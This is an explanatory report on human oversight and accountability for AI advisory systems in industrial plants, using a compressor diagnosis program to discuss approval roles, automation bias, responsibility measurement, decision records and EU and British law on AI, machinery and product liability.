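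In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies and seven partner bodies issued guidance that combines several of these remedies. The guidance concerns AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. One of its four principles is to build oversight and fail-safe practices into AI-enabled systems.

The agencies want people to stay involved in important decisions and plants to be able to keep running safely when the AI fails. They advise companies to include AI failures in their incident response plans. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage, as Bainbridge feared with earlier automation. A manual mode is therefore a pseudo-option unless people are trained to use it.

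The guidance is advisory and gives no response times or training hours for particular machines, so a company can claim to keep a person involved whether that person has 30 minutes or three seconds to respond. For the compressor, engineers would have to add the time calculation, a list of actions that need approval and a date for the next exercise without AI.

### Where companies keep people in approval roles

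*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes how companies arrange such checks in software engineering. In March and April 2026, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including energy, cars, defence and telecommunications. (Jan Bosch is a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology, and the study is unrelated to the Bosch factory's maintenance assistant.) The interviews were about building software with generative AI, so they are only indirect evidence about control rooms.

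One practitioner compared generative AI to "a genius junior engineer" who needs constant validation. At a supplier of crew-planning software for airlines, AI wrote 22% of the production code. Organizations can start using AI well before they decide who must approve its output. At one government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the rules for it.

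The amount of output also affects whether approval works. Bosch and colleagues cite research on AI producing code faster than people can review it. A reviewer who needs five minutes per change can check 12 an hour. If 30 arrive each hour, the company has to hire more reviewers, slow the program down or accept that someone will approve 18 changes without reading them.

In safety-critical work, a person's approval is not enough evidence by itself. A software architect for driver-assistance systems aimed for no more than one failure in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous operation. No reviewer could confirm such a rate by watching the system. An engineering consultant for underwater vehicles broke a customer's wish for one-button operation into 250 testable parts. Testing the parts is necessary but not sufficient. If each worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent,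 all 250 would work together only 78% of the time.

Bosch and colleagues propose that a company should match the authority it gives an AI system to its ability to check, contain and oversee it, because too much authority creates danger and too little causes needless delay. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes software that would handle approvals separately from the agents that request them. Engineers specify when a person must be involved, who that person is, what kind of response is needed and which channel carries the request. For the compressor, a request to change the load by more than 10% could appear on the control-room screen for the supervisor on duty, with the current readings and the applicable limits. If the request went by email, the supervisor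 would have formal authority over the change but little chance of using it in time.

Keeping these rules in one place makes them easier to inspect and change. Cheng and Cheng also suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that the agent can safely perform them alone. This inference is risky because people may approve proposals without checking them. If a proper check takes three minutes and half the approvals arrive within four seconds, the record is little evidence that the actions were right.

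Deliberate errors can show whether operators check the system's output, but a plant should use them only in simulator exercises. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone artificially increases its failures, and a false request on a live compressor could also delay the response to a real request.

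## Deciding who answers for the decision

When oversight fails, somebody has to explain the decision and bear its consequences. In a control room this is usually the operator, who took the final action. Whether that is fair depends on what the operator could know and change, so a plant should settle what operators can know and change, and what they answer for, before anything goes wrong.

### Responsible for somebody else's answer

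An operator who can only accept or reject a system's answer is still responsible for the outcome. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double bind and expected people to tend to respond in one of two ways. Some would always reject the answer, if necessary by finding reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others would always accept it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

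Suppose an operator gets ten times as much blame for wrongly refusing a recommendation as for following a wrong one. An operator who only wants to avoid blame will then refuse only if they think the chance that the system is wrong is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the system recommends stopping a hot compressor, this operator will stop it even when 80% sure that fresh grease explains the heat.

Woods contrasted consulting a program with calling in a human specialist. People who refer a problem to a specialist usually hand over both authority and responsibility. An operator who consults a program keeps the responsibility but has little influence on the answer.

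Having few options can also weaken people's sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos of a delivery drone in ten critical situations. Participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some, a simulated AI system narrowed the six actions to four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

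People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and had less influence. Having six options rather than two made no measurable difference. Participants rejected everything on offer in fewer than 2% of decisions, so the right to refuse had little practical effect.

The group with one action also made the fastest and most accurate decisions, because the simulated system was right in the first nine situations. A company that gives its operators a single "approve" button may therefore get better decisions but lose the sense of responsibility it wanted from a human check. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and a furnace operator may feel responsible even with only one button.

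### Blame and the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that people tend to blame the operator nearest the machine, even one who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., two maintenance workers who were clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

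The operators had to infer one important water level from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off pumps that the automatic system had started, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she objects to stopping the explanation there, because managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and designers had left out readings the operators needed.

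Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their press coverage. It shows how operators can end up with the blame, but not how often this happens. Later accounts of Three Mile Island also spread the blame more widely. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same risk with newer systems, giving the example of a nurse who must check a medical chatbot and is blamed for missing its dangerous advice.

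*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) judges whether such blame is fair by asking whether the person could practically have acted differently and whether they understood the situation well enough. An operator who had ten seconds to save a compressor with a broken bearing cage could not have acted differently. The operators at Three Mile Island could have, but their instruments misled them.

People who never have to answer for a decision may take less care over it. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports two experiments in which students and commercial pilots did simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors with it.

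Telling people they are accountable has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who felt accountable did perform better, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel that way. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were held accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which reminding users of their responsibility did not help.

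These results are a reason to hold operators accountable only for what they can check. An operator can fairly answer for ignoring a greasing entry on the screen, but not for a closed valve that no display shows.

### Measuring what a person contributes

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested a way to calculate how much a person adds to decisions made with a system's help. They use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. For a choice between two actions, entropy is 0 bits if the person always chooses the same one and 1 bit if each is equally likely:

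H = −Σ p × log₂ p

If X is the person's action and Y is the system's output, the person's share is

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the operator's action once the system's output is known. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the system, because no uncertainty remains, and 1, or 100%, if the operator's actions are unrelated to the output.

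Suppose an operator handles 100 doubtful compressor readings:

| | Operator stops | Operator keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends stopping | 45 | 5 |
| System recommends running | 5 | 45 |

The operator stops the machine in half of all cases, so H(X) is 1 bit. After either recommendation, the operator follows it 90% of the time, so

H(X|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

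The operator's share is therefore 47%, although they disagreed with the system only 10% of the time. If they had disagreed 1% of the time, their share would be 8%.

The formula does not measure whether decisions were right. An operator who overrides ten recommendations at random can score the same as one who catches ten errors. A high score therefore shows that the person influenced the decisions, but not that the influence was useful.

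Douer and Meyer ran two experiments with 90 students, who acted as quality inspectors and had to reject items that were too long. A classification system helped them by showing a red or green light. The researchers calculated the share of responsibility that an inspector using all the information perfectly would have, and compared it with the students' measured share and with how responsible the students felt. They scored felt responsibility from 1 to 7 by asking the students how much they had relied on the system and how much it had contributed.

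| Student's own accuracy | System | Ideal share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, but many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

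Measured and felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.943 across the six group averages. The students therefore judged their own influence fairly well. But the questions covered reliance and contribution, so the scores do not show whether anyone would have felt guilty about a mistake.

The gap between the ideal and measured shares was largest when students with low accuracy used an accurate system. They should have contributed about 12% but contributed 46% and 43%. In the first experiment, they would have done better by simply following the light. Giving a person more influence can therefore make decisions worse, and a company could raise the score by buying a less accurate system.

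A plant can use the measure when it designs a job. If the expected share is close to zero, making the operator formally responsible will not give them much influence on the outcome, even if they have full authority to override the system. Douer and Meyer warn that the measure is an average over many decisions and cannot determine responsibility for one past event, so a manager investigating a particular shutdown has to find out who did what.

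### A responsibility table for the compressor

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies, describes tables that link a swarm's actions to interface engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. The next table does something similar for the compressor.

| Role | Decides | Must know | Needs authority to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How the inference engine works and which uses the manual allows | Test results, known failures and what each supplied rule assumes | Correct or withdraw a faulty version and warn customers |
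| Knowledge owner | Which rules are in force | The reason for each limit, the test results and any changes to the equipment | Refuse a release and suspend a rule at once |
| Plant manager | Whether the system advises or acts, how many people are on shift and what they must produce | Response times, workload and the costs of failures and needless stops | Change targets, pay for training and take the system out of service |
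| Operator | Whether to stop the compressor now | Current readings, recent work and the system's known weaknesses | Refuse a recommendation and stop the machine without calling anyone |
| Maintenance engineer | Whether the bearing and sensors are sound and the machine can restart | Inspection results and the exact parts fitted | Open the machine and block a restart |

If someone has the duty but lacks the knowledge or authority in the same row, the plant has to supply what is missing or move the duty to someone else. Each duty also needs a named deputy for nights and holidays.

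*Crisis Governance at the Joints* reports a classification by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that helps find other gaps. In some cases nobody can justly take the blame, in others nobody can explain the decision, and in others nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. If the engineer who chose the 85 °C limit has left without recording why, nobody can explain a stop triggered by that limit. If no one has to tell the knowledge owner about a new type of bearing, nobody is in a position to prevent a missed fault.

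### What to record

To use the responsibility table after an event, the plant needs a record of what each person could see at the time. Here is an invented record for a compressor shutdown:

```
Time         14 May, 08:00
Input        vibration 7.2 mm/s; above 85 °C for 40 min; peak 181 Hz
             greasing logged 06:10; bearing type with 9 balls
Knowledge    rule set 12
Output       stop to inspect (R1, R2, R3)
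Decision     accepted by operator at 08:06; authority: shift procedure
Reason       vibration above limit; standby compressor available
Action       stop command 08:07; shaft speed zero 08:09
Result       inspected 11:30; old pit, no growth; stop not needed
```

The record of a decision should include the knowledge base's version number because the rules may change before an investigation begins. An investigator who opened today's version might find a corrected rule and wrongly conclude that the operator had misread the screen. The operator should give the reason at the time of the decision, since people tend to remember a decision differently once they know how it ended. The result may not be known until days later, so somebody has to add it to the record then.

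Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, describe a stricter design for language-model agents that change engineering files and start simulations. Before each decision, their design freezes a list of the exact versions of the objects, rules and observations involved. A later change creates a new list and leaves the old one intact, so an auditor can see what the decision relied on.

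Their design also requires more than a valid identity before an agent can act. The agent receives a temporary authorisation for one task, which specifies the permitted action, the object and an expiry time. If the equipment or rules change, the software has to check again before it acts. An agent permitted to lower the compressor's load at 08:00 could not use that permission to start the machine at noon, after a fitter had opened the casing.

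Wang and colleagues distinguish a command's reported success from its actual effect. In their example, an agent must widen the channels of a battery cooling plate from 1.5 to 1.6 mm. The design program reports that it has saved the file, but the width is still 1.5 mm. The record must therefore contain a measurement of the changed object as well as the program's success message. For the compressor, that measurement is the shaft speed after the stop command.

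Confirmed violations and missing facts go into separate lists. A confirmed violation leads to a refusal. If there is none but a required fact is missing, the decision has to wait. Waiting is sensible for a drawing, which does no harm in the meantime, but a compressor keeps running while the decision is pending. The plant therefore has to specify what the machine should do when a reading is missing.

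Wang and colleagues tested parts of this design with prototypes. None of 29 hazardous changes got through, but the researchers stress that the test cases were fixed and the result does not give a probability of safety. In another test, an adapter reported a match despite having evidence of a mismatch, so a complete record can still contain a false entry. The design covers only one company, so it does not settle how a plant and its supplier should share responsibility.

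### Whether human-written rules count as AI in the EU

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's introduction, excludes systems that automatically carry out operations using rules defined solely by people, but includes knowledge-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge. The compressor's three rules seem to fit both descriptions.

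The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 make the second reading more likely. They list expert systems, knowledge bases and inference engines among the techniques that can make software an AI system, and give early medical expert systems as an example. They exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. The compressor's diagnosis program is therefore probably an AI system, while the controller that cuts the power at 11 mm/s is not.

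An engineer could write the same three rules as fixed code and get the same recommendations, so the boundary may depend on how the program works internally. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. A company with a borderline system should record why it chose its classification.

### Which industrial systems are high-risk

Most of the Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first, in Annex III, covers particular uses. The second, under Article 6(1) and Annex I, covers products and safety components of products that EU product law already regulates and that need an independent conformity assessment. The table shows how some industrial systems would probably be classified under the 2024 text.

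| System | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis program that advises on a compressor in a car-parts factory | AI, but not high-risk |
| Camera that checks painted parts | AI, but not high-risk if it does not also rate workers |
| AI safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | High-risk under Annex III |
| Scheduling program that assigns jobs by workers' behaviour or personal traits | High-risk under Annex III |
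| AI safety component of pressure equipment that needs an independent assessment | High-risk under Article 6(1) |

The scheduling program is on the list because it affects people's working conditions. A plant manager may be surprised to see it there, since it cannot injure anyone directly.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. Negotiators disagreed over how to treat machinery, so a machine builder should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording.

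### Duties of the supplier and the plant

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which is usually the supplier. A high-risk system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the plant. The plant must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

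These duties match several columns of the responsibility table. An operator who has to call a supervisor before every stop may lack the authority that Article 26 requires. The Act sets no response times or staffing levels.

Under Article 25, a plant also takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Adding a correction for recent greasing is unlikely to transfer these duties, but turning an advisory program into the safety shutdown for a gas network could.

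### Machinery and product liability

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and treats software that performs a safety function as a possible safety component. An independent body must assess safety components that change their own behaviour through machine learning. Human-written rules do not trigger this requirement, but they must still meet the general safety requirements if they protect people from the machine.

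The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to be able to record data on their safety decisions and keep it available for a year. A log of interventions and later versions of the safety software must cover five years after each upload. If the compressor's knowledge base only gives advice, these rules apply to the separate safety controller, not to the advice.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) determines when a manufacturer has to compensate an injured person. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products, explicitly including software, that reach the market or enter service after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer does not comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes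 that the product was defective.

The directive covers death, injury and some damage to property, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes. A company therefore cannot use it to recover the cost of a wrecked industrial compressor or lost production. Those claims depend on contracts and other national law. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

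Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, whether or not a program counts as AI. Workers must also take reasonable care. If prosecutors show that an employer exposed workers to a risk, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The employer's duty covers many systems that are not high-risk under the AI Act, but it gives engineers less detail about logs and oversight than the AI Act does.

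### A wrong shutdown

On 14 May, the operator in the sample record accepted a recommendation to stop the compressor. The stop cost 40,000 euros. The inspection found no new damage, and the greasing at 06:10 had caused the heat.

According to the record, the compressor was using rule set 12, which did not account for greasing. Suppose the knowledge owner had approved a corrected version nine days earlier, but the plant manager had postponed installing it to avoid interrupting production. The manager must then answer for the delay, and the owner for not suspending the old rule in the meantime.

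The operator could have noticed the greasing entry, and it is reasonable to ask why they did not. But vibration was above the limit, which gave them a plausible reason to stop. Punishing them would teach the next operator to keep the machine running when in doubt, which is a more expensive mistake than stopping it unnecessarily.

In the EU, the program is probably not high-risk in this factory, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the loss either, because the only harm was lost production. The plant could claim against the supplier only if the contract or national law allowed it. A claim would be difficult here because the supplier did not delay the installation.

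### A missed fault

In the second case, the compressor has the eight-ball bearing, but the rule still checks for outer-ring damage at 180 Hz instead of 160 Hz. The system reports nothing for months. The bearing then fails, and a piece of the broken shaft injures a technician.

A plant that records only recommendations will have no entry to examine in this case, because the system made none. The plant therefore has to keep the input and rule version for checks that found nothing, too. At one check a day, this adds only 365 short entries a year. The entries would show a growing peak at 160 Hz and a bearing type that did not match the machine.

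If the operator's screen showed only the system's reports, the operator had no way to recognise the fault and should not take the blame. The maintenance engineer knew about the new bearing but may not have known that a rule depended on the number of balls in it. The knowledge owner should have recorded that it did, and the plant manager should have made sure that the owner was told about changed parts. The supplier shares responsibility if it provided the rule without explaining the assumption.

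The injured technician may have a claim under the Product Liability Directive if the software was defective, caused the injury and reached the market after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older software. A supplier whose manual clearly required a new setting for each type of bearing would have a stronger defence. National law on workplace accidents determines what the employer owes the technician.

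If the same program protected a gas supply network, it could be classed as high-risk from December 2027. The plant would then have to assign trained people with the authority to intervene, keep the logs and report the accident. In Great Britain, an inspector could ask why the employer had no procedure for reporting changed parts. A form with a space for the new part number costs almost nothing, so the employer would struggle to argue that it was not reasonably practicable.
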